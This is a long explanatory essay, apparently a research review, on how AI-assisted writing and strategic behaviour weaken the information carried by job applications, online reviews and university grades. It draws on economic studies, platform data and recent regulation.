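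A text generator cannot produce a record of completed jobs, but that record does not replace the information letters used to provide. In Galdin and Silbert's model, a worker's reputation, country and speed in finding the job together account for only about 3% of the differences in ability. Applicants who have never won a job on the platform have no such record, and a good letter was one of the few ways they could stand out. Their share of applicants rose from 71% to 84%.

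Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. Employers kept hiring, but this finding is weak evidence about whether they picked the right people. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the hiring rate falls by only 1.5% while the most able workers lose about a fifth of their jobs. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that platforms could use AI to highlight workers who have completed similar jobs. Employers could also hire someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest.

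### Tests against known expertise

Platform records cannot show whether a rejected applicant would have done better than the one the employer chose. Cowgill and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting writers whose experience they already knew. In 2023, they asked 343 people to write pitches for a job or for a start-up idea. Each person had experience in one of two fields, such as data science and management consulting, but wrote pitches for both. They wrote each pitch without ChatGPT first and could then use it to improve what they had written. Then 801 people with hiring or investing experience read eight pitches each and estimated the chance that the writer had worked in the field.

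The pitches were weak evidence of expertise with or without AI. Evaluators placed 12.4% of the pitches by real experts in their highest band of confidence, and 10.5% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Their average squared error, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, was 0.30 for the pitches written without ChatGPT, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

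ChatGPT made the pitches even less informative, but the size of the loss depends on the measure. The reported 4–9% increase in screening error spans a 4% rise in evaluators' uncertainty and a 9% rise in squared error on a logarithmic scale. Without the logarithm, average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance. Evaluators knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with. They rated these slightly higher for quality, but on average put the chance that the writer was an expert at 45% with or without ChatGPT. They also said they would pay 6–9% more, or a little over $2 per pitch, for costlier evidence such as a background check on a candidate or market research on a business idea. In a follow-up survey, recruiters most often preferred interviews.

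Evaluators became more accurate when the writers came from countries where English is not the main language, such as Poland, Mexico and South Korea. In this group, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices. On the logarithmic scale, evaluators' errors fell by about a sixth for these writers and rose by nearly a fifth for writers from English-speaking countries. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts know the English vocabulary of their trade well enough to steer ChatGPT, while novices with limited English do not. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the loss, because evaluators' uncertainty did not fall reliably for the non-English-speaking countries. The gain also depends on ChatGPT needing skilled direction.

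### Cover letters for graduate jobs

*Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February 2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary hiring. In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The researchers randomly gave some students access to ChatGPT, then in its free 3.5 version, and blocked it for the rest. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing there were two groups.

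ChatGPT raised the letters' grades by 0.22 standard deviations on average and by 0.32 near the bottom of the range, and it cut spelling and grammar errors by more than a third. But recruiters did not become clearly more willing to interview the writers. The letters improved mostly in their opening and closing paragraphs, while recruiters' willingness to interview depended mainly on the applicant's motivation and the letter's clarity. Students asked for help with motivation in nearly three-quarters of their conversations with ChatGPT, but grades for that section did not improve significantly. Neither did grades for clarity, possibly because ChatGPT's longer words made the letters harder to read and offset the benefit of fewer errors.

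The interview result is tentative. Recruiters rated their willingness to invite each student on a five-point scale but did not issue real invitations. With so few students, the estimate is consistent with anything from a moderate fall to a doubling in the odds of a better rating.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters working online each graded five letters from a set of twelve. When the researchers asked some of them which letters ChatGPT had helped with, they were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers told another group exactly which letters involved ChatGPT. This group gave AI-assisted letters about the same grades as recruiters who knew only that some letters were AI-assisted. But they gave higher grades to strong letters that students had written alone, and were more willing to interview those students.

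Disclosure might therefore restore some of the reward for writing a good letter unaided. But the finding for strong letters comes from only four letters, two of each kind, and real applicants would have to disclose truthfully. Someone who used ChatGPT has a reason to deny it, and recruiters cannot tell. Till Wicker, one of the four economists who did the research, doubts that compulsory disclosure would be effective at present, according to IO+'s news report *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances* (2026). He expects employers to look for alternatives such as short introductory interviews.

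Writing help does not always make applications less informative. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a field experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which a writing tool without generative AI helped job seekers get hired more often and at higher wages, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. Abbas Nejad and colleagues attribute the difference from ChatGPT to what each tool does. The earlier tool suggested corrections to short profiles that workers had written themselves, many of them in a second language, which made it easier for employers to see what the workers had to offer. ChatGPT can also supply the content, so a letter may reflect the applicant's own abilities much less.

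### Do the freelance results carry over?

All four studies found that AI improved the average application but, overall, made applications less informative. Where the studies compared strong and weak applicants, the weak usually gained more. Qian and Yu similarly conclude from this research that better applications need not lead to better selection. The four studies' agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because two of them, one by Galdin and Silbert and the other by Cui and colleagues, examined the same tool on the same platform.

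The studies differ on whether using AI helps the applicant. On Freelancer.com it seems to have brought more callbacks for two months, while the Dutch students saw no clear benefit. These findings are compatible because a better letter helps an applicant while employers still trust letters and few rivals use AI. Both conditions were disappearing by 2024. The recruiters in the second Dutch experiment already believed that 61% of applicants used AI.

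AI-written applications may do less harm to ordinary employers than to clients on Freelancer.com. A freelance client chooses among strangers for a job worth about $100, and sees little more than a price, a profile and some 90 words of text. A company can also read a CV, call a referee and hold interviews, so a misleading letter may waste an hour of a recruiter's time rather than lead to a bad hire. However, a company that interviews only the applicants with the best letters never meets the candidates it wrongly rejected.

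The freelance results may understate the harm to people starting out. Employers on Freelancer.com can fall back on each applicant's review score when letters become less useful, but a graduate applying for a first job or a school leaver applying to college has no comparable record. Cui and colleagues make this point and call their finding of unchanged hiring rates preliminary. Companies in the Dutch experiment used letters to judge motivation and personal fit, which a CV shows poorly.

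Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate that AI-written letters could make matching graduates to firms up to 0.8% less efficient. Like Galdin and Silbert's 1%, this figure comes from a simulation. Both figures are totals, so some people could lose a lot even if the overall loss is small. Neither study followed ordinary employers' hires over several years to see whether later hires performed worse.

The AI in all four studies dates from 2023 and 2024, so some findings may be out of date. The one most likely to be outdated is that ChatGPT could not improve the section on motivation. If current models can write a convincing motivation section, weaker applicants may now get the interviews that the Dutch students did not get.

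Employers are using AI too. IO+ cites a survey of about 1,000 US hiring managers in which nearly all used it for at least part of the selection process. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' letters without telling it which ones it had helped write, it consistently gave those letters higher marks. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a similar bias that does not depend on the candidate's quality. An applicant's score may therefore depend partly on whether they used a model whose writing the employer's software favors.

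## What do fake reviews show about ratings that can be bought?

Readers take a fake review for the opinion of a customer with nothing to gain, although the seller or a rival wrote it or paid for it. A cover letter is different because the employer knows that the applicant wrote it to get the job. Sellers bought reviews long before AI could write them, so research on fake reviews shows what happens to ratings when people can pay to change them.

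### Could fake reviews be harmless?

In theory, fake reviews can make ratings more informative. Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, showed that the outcome depends on which sellers fake the most. Suppose honest reviews would give a good kettle 4.2 stars and a poor one 3.8. If the good kettle's maker buys enough praise to reach 4.6 and the poor one's maker reaches only 3.9, the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.7 stars and shoppers can tell the kettles apart more easily. If the poor kettle's maker buys far more, so that both reach 4.6, shoppers learn nothing from the ratings. In Cowgill and colleagues' model, the effect of AI help on job applications depends on much the same condition.

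Whether good or bad sellers buy more fake reviews depends on which of them gains more from an extra one. Buyers of a good kettle come back, so its maker may gain more from winning a first-time customer. But a good kettle also gets praise without its maker paying for it, and ratings stop at five stars, so a poor kettle's rating has more room to rise. *Promotional Chat on the Internet* (Mayzlin, 2006) models competing firms that post their own praise among honest customers' reviews. In the model, makers of worse products spend more on fake praise. Shoppers make worse choices as a result, though the harm is smaller when more honest customers post.

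Sellers can also waste money on fake reviews that fool no one. Readers come to expect some fake reviews and mark down sellers who post none, much as employers come to expect effort in cover letters and mark down applicants who don't make it. Dellarocas called this a "rat race" and showed that, when honest reviews are accurate enough, sellers of every quality would be better off if nobody could post fake ones.

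### Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, could test these theories because they observed sellers buying reviews, whereas earlier researchers had mostly had to infer fakery from suspicious patterns. They sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers ask people to buy a product and leave a good review in return for compensation. Over nine months, the assistants found about 1,500 such products and noted when sellers were recruiting reviewers for each one.

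Once a seller started recruiting fake reviewers, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. Sales went from about 16 units a week to about 20, and the product moved up Amazon's search results and stayed there for several weeks. But many sellers cut their prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so we can't attribute all of these gains to the reviews.

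In mid-March 2020, Amazon briefly deleted reviews at a much higher rate than usual, which created a natural experiment. Sellers who happened to recruit fake reviewers just before or during this purge gained few extra reviews, so He and colleagues used them as the comparison group. They measured how much sales changed after sellers recruited at other times, then subtracted the change for the comparison group. The fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%, roughly the difference between 10,000th place and 8,400th.

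This works only if Amazon did not target particular kinds of product in the purge and the two groups' sales had been moving in parallel beforehand. He and colleagues checked both and found no problem. But the purge coincided with the start of the pandemic, when demand rose for some goods and collapsed for others. Their method removes shocks that hit every product in the same week, but not shocks that hit only some.

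After sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' average ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks, one-star reviews took a larger share, and sales dropped. This suggests that many of the products were not good, since honest customers should go on praising a good product. Ratings fell partly because the average lost its paid five-star reviews. However, 4.1 is also lower than the 4.3 these products had before their sellers recruited reviewers. One possible reason is that some sellers had already been buying reviews unnoticed. Another likely reason is that people who paid for a 4.5-star kettle and received something worse rated it harshly.

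The evidence from Amazon favours Mayzlin's prediction. Some products with high ratings and many reviews bought fake reviews too, but He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) conclude in *The Market for Fake Reviews* that most of the products that did so were low-quality. One-star reviews rose most among young products, which could best justify buying a few early reviews to get noticed. Dellarocas's result is still mathematically valid, but its condition seems not to hold in this market.

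### Hotels that can post and hotels that must book

A website can make fake reviews more expensive by accepting reviews only from people who have paid. In 2011, anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night there through its site in the previous six months. They had to pay by credit card, so Expedia also knew who they were. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, used this difference to study 2,931 American hotels reviewed on both sites.

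They started from a model in which two rival hotels each decide how much fake praise to post about themselves and how much fake criticism to post about the other. The most profitable amount of fake praise works out as

fake praise = p / (2 × t × δ),

where p is the room price, t is how strongly travellers prefer one hotel over the other for reasons other than quality, and δ is the damage the hotel suffers if someone catches it. Fake criticism follows the same formula with its own damage term. Hotels therefore fake more when they are close substitutes and less when exposure would hurt more.

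Getting caught faking reviews hurts large owners more than small ones, because a fake review helps one hotel but the penalty can fall on every hotel in the group. When TripAdvisor learned that an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland had solicited favourable reviews, it put a warning on that hotel and also removed reviews from other hotels with the same owner. The model therefore predicts that independent hotels with small owners fake the most reviews.

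Mayzlin and colleagues found that the gap between a hotel's TripAdvisor and Expedia reviews was larger where the incentive to cheat was stronger. They looked at how the gap varied across hotels because the two sites' users may have different tastes, which could also make their reviews differ. The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, 37 of them with five stars and 30 with one or two. They estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, and that a hotel within half a kilometre of such an independent hotel had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel.

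The evidence that hotels post fake negative reviews of their competitors is stronger than the evidence that they post fake praise for themselves. TripAdvisor's users may simply like small independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, and the estimated effects of ownership on five-star reviews halved once the researchers accounted for other features of the hotel. It is much harder to explain why honest guests would rate a hotel lower depending on who owns the one next door, since few of them know who does.

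Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, found similar incentives among restaurants on Yelp. They used the reviews that Yelp's filter had set aside as a stand-in for fakes. Restaurants were more likely to post fake reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains were less likely to do so. Restaurants that faced more competition received more negative fake reviews.

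Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. To raise its average from 4.0 to 4.5 stars, a business needs as many fake five-star reviews as it has honest reviews, which means ten for a new café and a thousand for a famous one. Lowering a rival from 4.5 to 4.0 takes only one fake one-star review for every six honest ones. So where most ratings are high, a business needs about a sixth as many fake reviews to lower a rival's average by half a star as to raise its own by the same amount. But attacking a rival helps only if the customers it loses come to the attacker, which is why it matters whether there is a hotel next door.

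### What a verified purchase costs a cheat

Expedia's rule led to fewer reviews. Its hotels averaged 42, about a third as many as on TripAdvisor, and with fewer honest reviews, each fake that gets through moves a hotel's average rating further.

A purchase requirement also doesn't stop anyone who is willing to pay for the purchase. The reviewers in the Facebook groups really did buy the products. Suppose a kettle sells for $20, costs $6 to make and ship, and Amazon keeps $3 of the price. A seller who refunds the reviewer's $20 loses the $6 and the $3, so the review costs $9 before any commission. That is a good deal for a seller who expects many more sales from it. But a hotel that wants to attack the one across the street has to pay that rival to get a verified review. Purchase checks therefore deter attacks on rivals better than they deter self-praise.

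Even without fraud, verified reviews can also make a company's rating too high if the company chose which customers to ask. On Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies, unverified reviews of a company average about one star lower than verified ones. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* suggests several possible reasons, including that companies encourage satisfied customers to leave verified reviews.

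### What platforms catch

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million reviews as fake in 2025, 11% of all those submitted, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). Automated systems made 91% of the removals. Trustpilot had removed 4.5 million the year before, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026), which also reports the company's warning that fraudsters are using AI to work on a larger scale.

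These figures count only the reviews Trustpilot caught, so they are a poor guide to how many fakes readers see. People submitted about 70 million reviews in 2025. If the filter caught nine in ten fakes and removed nothing genuine, about 0.9 million fakes got through, or 1.4% of what the site published. If it caught only half, 7.8 million got through, or 12.5%. Trustpilot would report the same number of removals in both cases. Both estimates would change if some of the removed reviews were genuine.

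The yearly rise in removals is just as ambiguous, because it could come from more fraud, better detection or a stricter filter. TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI* reported that Trustpilot credited its improved systems when automatic removals rose by 53% in 2024. It is hard to accept that explanation for one year's increase and then treat the next year's as evidence of a surge in AI fraud.

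Removal rates are also hard to compare between sites. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study of 2.7 million Google Maps reviews in which 1.95% disappeared within a week. Reviews that named a member of staff disappeared at almost exactly the same rate as the others, even though Google had introduced a rule on such reviews in April. A lower removal rate than Trustpilot's could mean that Google receives fewer fakes or that it misses more.

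Outside checks can find fake reviews that filters miss. The British consumer group Which? bought fake reviews for *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*. One five-star review it found, in French, stated that both the company and its reviews were fake, and two accounts had posted it within two days. Another business scored 4.9 on Trustpilot even though the site had flagged it for misleading behaviour. First-time reviewers had left 91% of its five-star ratings. Trustpilot removed suspected fakes after the investigation.

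### Reviews written by AI

Readers can no longer be expected to spot a machine-written review. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 people in the UK 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half came from Amazon customers and half from OpenAI's o1 model, which was told to vary the length, write casually and make occasional spelling mistakes. Participants correctly judged whether a review was real or fake 50.8% of the time. They called 36% of the AI reviews fake and 34% of the real ones, so a reader's judgment that a review was fake had a likelihood ratio of about 1.05.

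Seven language models did no better, scoring between 36% and 50%. They called most reviews real and together caught only 9% of the fakes. People distrusted glowing reviews, so they caught AI-written praise more often than AI-written complaints, but they also rejected many honest five-star reviews. This bias gives fraudsters another reason to post fake complaints about rivals.

The test was small, with 50 reviews of one type of product, and participants had no information about the reviewers. On a real site, readers can look at a reviewer's other posts, and the platform has much more data, such as bursts of activity from new accounts. Trustpilot's systems look for such patterns. The experiment shows that the text alone is no longer useful evidence, at least to people and to general-purpose chatbots.

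This makes it hard to say how common AI-written reviews are, because counting them requires recognising them. A 2023 UK government study, which Meng and colleagues cite, estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake, but that figure includes fakes written by people. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* avoids the problem by looking for sudden changes around ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI cut its prices or released new models. Its data cover 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from those years, and it compares the seven days before each date with the seven days after. Verified reviews, which are harder to fake, serve as the control group.

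After these dates, the share of one-star ratings among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified ones, and the share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points. The shift peaked three to five days after the event and then faded. It followed new model releases, while price cuts alone had no clear effect. Companies with the fewest reviews and those with the most were affected most.

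The researchers favour the explanation that firms use better AI to attack competitors. This fits the arithmetic of ratings, the bias that Meng and colleagues found, and the prices of AI models. Generating a typical 33-word review cost well under a cent even on the most expensive model the study listed, so firms had more reason to respond to more convincing writing than to a price cut.

Another possible explanation is that Trustpilot removes fake praise more successfully than fake criticism, so that only the attacks remain visible. Dissatisfied customers may also have used the new models to write complaints they would not otherwise have bothered with. The data do not show who wrote any review. Most of the effect comes from only four release dates. More uniform text and a higher total number of reviews would be signs of mass production, but neither appeared clearly. Other research that the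 paper cites found the opposite, with AI-written reviews more often favourable. The result is good evidence that something changed in those weeks, but weaker evidence of a campaign against rivals.

The average rating across tens of thousands of companies fell by less than 0.02 stars, too little for shoppers to notice. But if the whole change came from attacks on one company in a hundred, each of those companies would have lost about 1.7 stars from that week's unverified reviews. That could be ruinous for a café with a dozen reviews, while most ratings on the site would remain as informative as before.

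None of these studies compares ratings with an independent measure of quality before and after AI, so they don't show whether stars still predict quality as well as they did. Honest customers also use AI, which complicates the question. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that reviews polished by AI may keep the customer's star rating but end up with generic wording, which could make it harder for recommendation software to learn what that person likes. The generic wording could also give readers less detail.

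### Laws against fake reviews

Authorities used general consumer law against fake reviews well before AI. In 2009 the cosmetic surgery company Lifestyle Lift agreed to pay $300,000 to settle claims in New York that it had posted fake reviews of itself. In 2012 the UK's advertising regulator told TripAdvisor to stop promising reviews from "real travelers", because the site could not be sure that real travelers had written them.

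Newer laws cover fake reviews explicitly. A US Federal Trade Commission rule, in force since October 2024, bans businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-written reviews attributed to nonexistent customers, and allows fines for knowing violations. In December 2025 the commission warned ten companies that they might be breaking the rule. Since April 2025, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has required any business that publishes customer reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes, including reviews that conceal a payment.

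The British approach sensibly puts the duty on the party that can see accounts and posting patterns, since the sellers and brokers are often abroad. But a platform may have an incentive not to look very hard, because fake praise can raise its revenue by increasing sales or allowing higher prices, as He et al. note. Osborne (2026) reports in *Five Stars Only*, written for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, that Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has such an incentive. The inquiry is still open and has made no finding. Osborne also reports that the UK's competition regulator has investigated several of the largest platforms.

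Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million in March 2026. It questioned whether the reviews were representative as well as whether they were authentic, so removing every fake review might not have satisfied it. Trustpilot disputes the findings and said it would appeal.

### What AI makes cheaper

Posting a fake review requires a text, an account and, on some sites, a purchase. It also risks exposure. AI has made the text almost free, but the text was never the main expense. A decade ago, people on the freelance site Fiverr offered to post a hotel review for $5. Generating the text for less than a cent saves most of that only if the account is free. In the kettle example, the $9 for the product is the same whether a person or an AI writes the review.

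AI has so far changed the cost of fraud very little on sites that require a purchase. It matters more on sites where anyone can post, because it removes a natural limit on volume. Mayzlin and colleagues assumed that each extra fake review costs more than the last, since it must not resemble the earlier ones. A language model can write thirty different reviews, in several languages, as easily as one. Fraudsters are then limited by the supply of accounts that look real. An account with a long and varied history becomes more valuable to them, and also more useful to readers deciding whom to believe.

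AI may also have changed the kind of review fraud that occurs. A vague five-star review was always easy to write, but a detailed complaint about a hotel the writer had never visited took imagination. If new models did cause the rise in one-star reviews on Trustpilot, they did so by making such complaints more convincing rather than cheaper. An honest business can refuse to buy praise, but it can do little about fake complaints.

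Accounts may not stay expensive. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* notes that AI systems can now browse the web and act on platforms autonomously, which could let one person run many reviewers unless sites ask for proof that each is a different person. The rewards for faking reviews are also growing, because shoppers increasingly ask AI for recommendations. Business Quarter describes a March 2026 study, carried out for Trustpilot, in which AI answers about 1,926 brands cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site. A fake review on a site like that can now influence people who never visit it.

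## What does grade inflation show about judges who prefer to be generous?

Unlike fake reviews, grades can lose information without anyone being paid or lying. A high mark has no downside for the teacher, pleases the student and spares both of them an argument, while the employer it may mislead has no say. The trend began long before AI. At Harvard, A's made up 24% of undergraduate letter grades in 2005 and 60% in 2025, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*.

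Suppose an employer wants students from the top fifth of a class, and teachers rank everyone correctly. If the top 24% get A's, every student the employer wants has one, as do 5% of the others, so an A has a likelihood ratio of 20. If the top 60% get A's, half of the others have one too, and the ratio falls to 2. The chance that a student with an A is in the top fifth drops from 83% to 33%. A whole transcript is more informative than a single grade, but it also has a ceiling, because nobody can do better than straight A's.

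Grades can rise without becoming less informative. *Is the Sky Falling?*, an analysis of four nationally representative American samples, found that grades lost little if any of their signalling power in the decades after 1972. It also found that grades rose in high schools but fell at four-year colleges. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026), however, cites evidence that average grades rose at nine large public universities and that changes in the student body cannot explain the rise. *Is the Sky Falling?* is also too old to cover the recent rise in grades at Harvard.

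### Why employers can't simply discount high grades

*A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2005 working paper, published in a journal in 2007) starts from the fact that employers usually don't know how lenient each school is, so they can't simply correct for it. A school that gives many A's may be lenient or have an unusually strong class.

Suppose a school has 100 students a year. One year in three, 60 of them are good, and in the other years only 30 are. Employers see how many A's the school gives but not which kind of year it was. They pay a premium of 10 for a student they are sure is good and nothing extra for one they are sure is mediocre. The school wants its graduates to earn high premiums, but it gives three times as much weight to the premiums of good students, because their success does more for its reputation and donations.

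In a weak year, an honest school gives 30 A's and scores 3 × 30 × 10 = 900. If employers believed every A, the school could give 60, half of them to mediocre students, and score 900 + 300 = 1,200, so it would have a reason to inflate. But if it inflated in every weak year, only two-thirds of its A's would go to good students. An A would then be worth 6.7 instead of 10, and inflating would score 800, less than the 900 from honest grading.

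The outcome lies in between. The school inflates in half of its weak years, so employers who see 60 A's are equally likely to be looking at a strong class or an inflated weak one. Three-quarters of those A's are deserved, each is worth 7.5, and the school scores 900 in a weak year whether it inflates or not. In general, the chance that a school inflates in a weak year is

p = [s / (1 − s)] × (G / g) × 1 / (R − 1),

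where s is the chance of a strong year, G and g are the numbers of good students in strong and weak years, and R is the extra weight on good students. If the formula gives 1 or more, the school always inflates.

Inflation doesn't help the school in weak years and hurts it in strong ones, when its 60 deserved A's score 1,350 instead of 1,800. The school would be better off if it could commit to honest grading, but once employers trust its grades, it has no reason to grade honestly in any single year.

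The formula also shows why elite schools may inflate more. If strong years came half the time, the school in the example would inflate in every weak year, because a large number of A's would be easier to believe. A school that gave its good students only double weight would do the same, because concern for those students is all that restrains it. The model explains why grades are inflated but not why they keep rising. To explain the rise, Chan and colleagues point to students and parents who expect more for their money, and to universities that use student ratings in promotion decisions.

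Inflation can also spread between schools. Suppose two schools have strong and weak years equally often, and both have the same kind of year 80% of the time because they recruit similar students. The first school inflates grades in half of its weak years. When it inflates, employers put the chance that its class is strong at 44% on average if the second school grades honestly, but at 67% if the second school always gives many A's. Employers become suspicious when an honest second school awards few A's in the same year, and they lose that check if the second school is always lenient.

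### What happened when universities limited high marks

Within a university, a teacher who is alone in grading strictly gets complaints, poor ratings and fewer students. In Harvard FAS's *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)* (2026), Alisha Holland, a professor who helped draft Harvard's new grading rules, argued that urging colleagues to be stricter tends to have "small, temporary, and uneven effects", and that junior and female faculty know best the consequences of trying alone. A cap instead makes all teachers stricter at the same time.

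In 2004, Wellesley College in Massachusetts told instructors to keep the average grade in most introductory and intermediate courses at or below a B+. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana evaluated the policy in 2014 by comparing departments that had been above the limit, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, with economics and the sciences, which had been below it. Instructors complied, and grades at the top of the scale spread out. But the affected departments lost enrolments and majors, students rated their professors lower, and racial gaps in grades widened. Some students had evidently been choosing those departments partly for the grades.

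Princeton set a softer target in the same year, asking departments to limit A-range grades to about 35% of all grades. It dropped the target in 2014, after a faculty committee concluded that people mistook it for a quota and that it added to students' stress. A university that acts alone also puts its graduates at a disadvantage with employers who compare a Princeton B+ with an A from elsewhere at face value. Chan and colleagues show that inflation becomes more frequent as more employers take grades at face value.

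Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 in May 2026 to limit A's in each course to 20% of the students plus four. The limit takes effect in fall 2027 and will be reviewed after three years. A class of 80 can have 20 A's and a class of 20 can have eight, according to GBH's *Harvard limits number of students who get A grades* (2026). The extra four matter most in small classes, where 60% of students in a class of ten can still get A's, as can everyone in a class of five. Supporters expected about 35% of grades to be A's, much as in 2011, and about 60% of courses already complied.

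The faculty also agreed to award internal honours by students' average percentile rank in their courses instead of their grade-point average, so students will gain less by choosing lenient courses. It rejected a "satisfactory-plus" grade for courses that opt out of the cap, so those courses can mark students only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

In a student association survey, 85% of the students who responded rejected the cap. Some critics called it an arbitrary quota that takes a judgment away from teachers. The classicist Richard Thomas agreed that inflation was a real problem but feared "cut-throat competition" in classes of 20 or fewer, where he thinks students should learn together. Stephanie Burt, an English professor who voted for the cap, accepted that it would discourage collaboration on group work but still thought the cap was worthwhile.

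### Rank and mastery

Harvard's guidelines reserve the A for "extraordinary distinction", a standard that a whole class could in principle meet or miss. A cap limits how many students receive an A, but it cannot enforce that standard. Instructors may award fewer, but one who prefers to be generous will use the whole allowance, so a class of 80 will have 20 A's whether it is strong or weak. The grade then shows that a student was in the top quarter of that class, but not how much of the subject they know.

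Some decisions require a ranking, and others require evidence that a candidate meets a standard. A committee with one scholarship to award needs to rank the applicants. A hospital hiring a pharmacist needs to know that the candidate can calculate a dose, and doing better than classmates doesn't prove that.

Rank also depends on who else enrolled. A student who would come tenth in an ordinary physics course may come thirtieth in the advanced one, and so can lose an A under a cap by choosing the harder class. Average percentile rank stops rewarding students for choosing generous teachers, but it has the same weakness because it rewards them for choosing courses with weaker classmates.

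In the example of the school with 100 students, a limit of 30 A's would make every A trustworthy. But in each strong year 30 good students would get B's, and employers could not tell them apart from the 40 mediocre students who also got B's. By the school's own scoring, the cap would do slightly worse than the inflation it replaced, averaging 1,029 a year against 1,050. Harvard's rule has a similar drawback, although the A-minus softens it. Because A-minuses are unlimited, a lenient instructor can give one to everybody who misses an A, and a reader then learns who was at the top of the class but very little about anyone else.

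### Has AI made grades less informative?

AI could raise grades even if teachers became no more generous, because students can use it to submit better work than they could produce themselves. Researchers have looked for this effect by comparing how grades changed after ChatGPT's release in courses where AI could do much of the graded work and in courses where it could do little.

Chirikov studied 319 courses at a large public university in Texas from 2018 to 2025. He measured each course's exposure to AI as the share of its required tasks that involved writing or coding, according to its syllabus from just before ChatGPT. Going from no such tasks to only such tasks was associated with a rise of 13 percentage points in the share of A's, from an average of 44%. Average exposure was 0.24, which implies about three more A's per hundred students. The rise was concentrated in courses where homework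 counted for more than 30% of the grade, and was close to zero in the others. If students had been learning more, their marks should also have risen in courses that relied on exams. The share of tasks that were oral presentations, which AI is less able to do for a student, had no effect on grades.

*Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) compares courses at an Israeli university that based at least 40% of the grade on take-home work or presentations with courses that based at most 10% on them. Average grades in the first group rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 relative to the second. The chance of failing fell by about 30%, and weak students gained most. The second-year effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only otherwise similar courses.

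Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, which covers 1.2 million course grades at a public university in the American Midwest. They defined a course's susceptibility as the share of its final grade that came from unsupervised work in 2019. Grades in a fully susceptible course rose by 0.01 points on a four-point scale if the pandemic's effects on grading had worn off by 2023, and by 0.07 if they had persisted. Only the second estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The data rule out a rise of more than 0.11 points, about a third of the difference between a B and a B+.

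Grades across all courses at that university were rising by about 0.03 points a year before the pandemic. Since ChatGPT's release, they have averaged 0.14 points above their pre-pandemic level. AI could account for at most 0.06 points in a course of average susceptibility. The general rise, whatever its cause, was larger than AI's measured effect on the exposed courses.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

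Zumel Dumlao and colleagues put the three sets of results on a common scale by comparing high-exposure courses with low-exposure ones in each.

| Study | Courses counted as highly exposed | Extra rise in grades, on a four-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hausman and colleagues | At least 40% of the grade from take-home work or presentations | 0.04 to 0.10, depending on how the 100-point scale is converted |
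| Chirikov | Any writing or coding tasks | 0.03 |
| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues | More than two-thirds of the grade from unsupervised work | −0.02 to 0.05 |

The ranges overlap, and most of the differences could be chance. The researchers disagree more about what such a rise means than about its size. Chirikov emphasizes the top of the scale, where a small change in the average can turn many A-minuses into A's. At the Midwestern university, the share of A's in fully susceptible courses rose by 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the assumption about the pandemic, but that share had been climbing since 2016.

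The pandemic explains part of the difference. Many courses moved to take-home assessment in 2020 and returned to exams at different times, so a 2022 syllabus may reflect an emergency arrangement. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues' lower estimate rose from 0.01 to 0.08 when they measured susceptibility from 2022 courses instead of 2019 ones. Chirikov used 2022 syllabuses, but his results hardly changed when he dropped the fall of 2020 or started the comparison in 2021.

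The studies also define exposure to AI differently. A take-home set of physics problems counts as exposed in the Midwestern study but not in the Texan one, which looks at writing and coding. Presentations count as exposed in the Israeli study but not in the Midwestern one. The Midwestern syllabus archive also lacks some of the largest programmes, including business and computer science, where AI may have changed coursework a lot.

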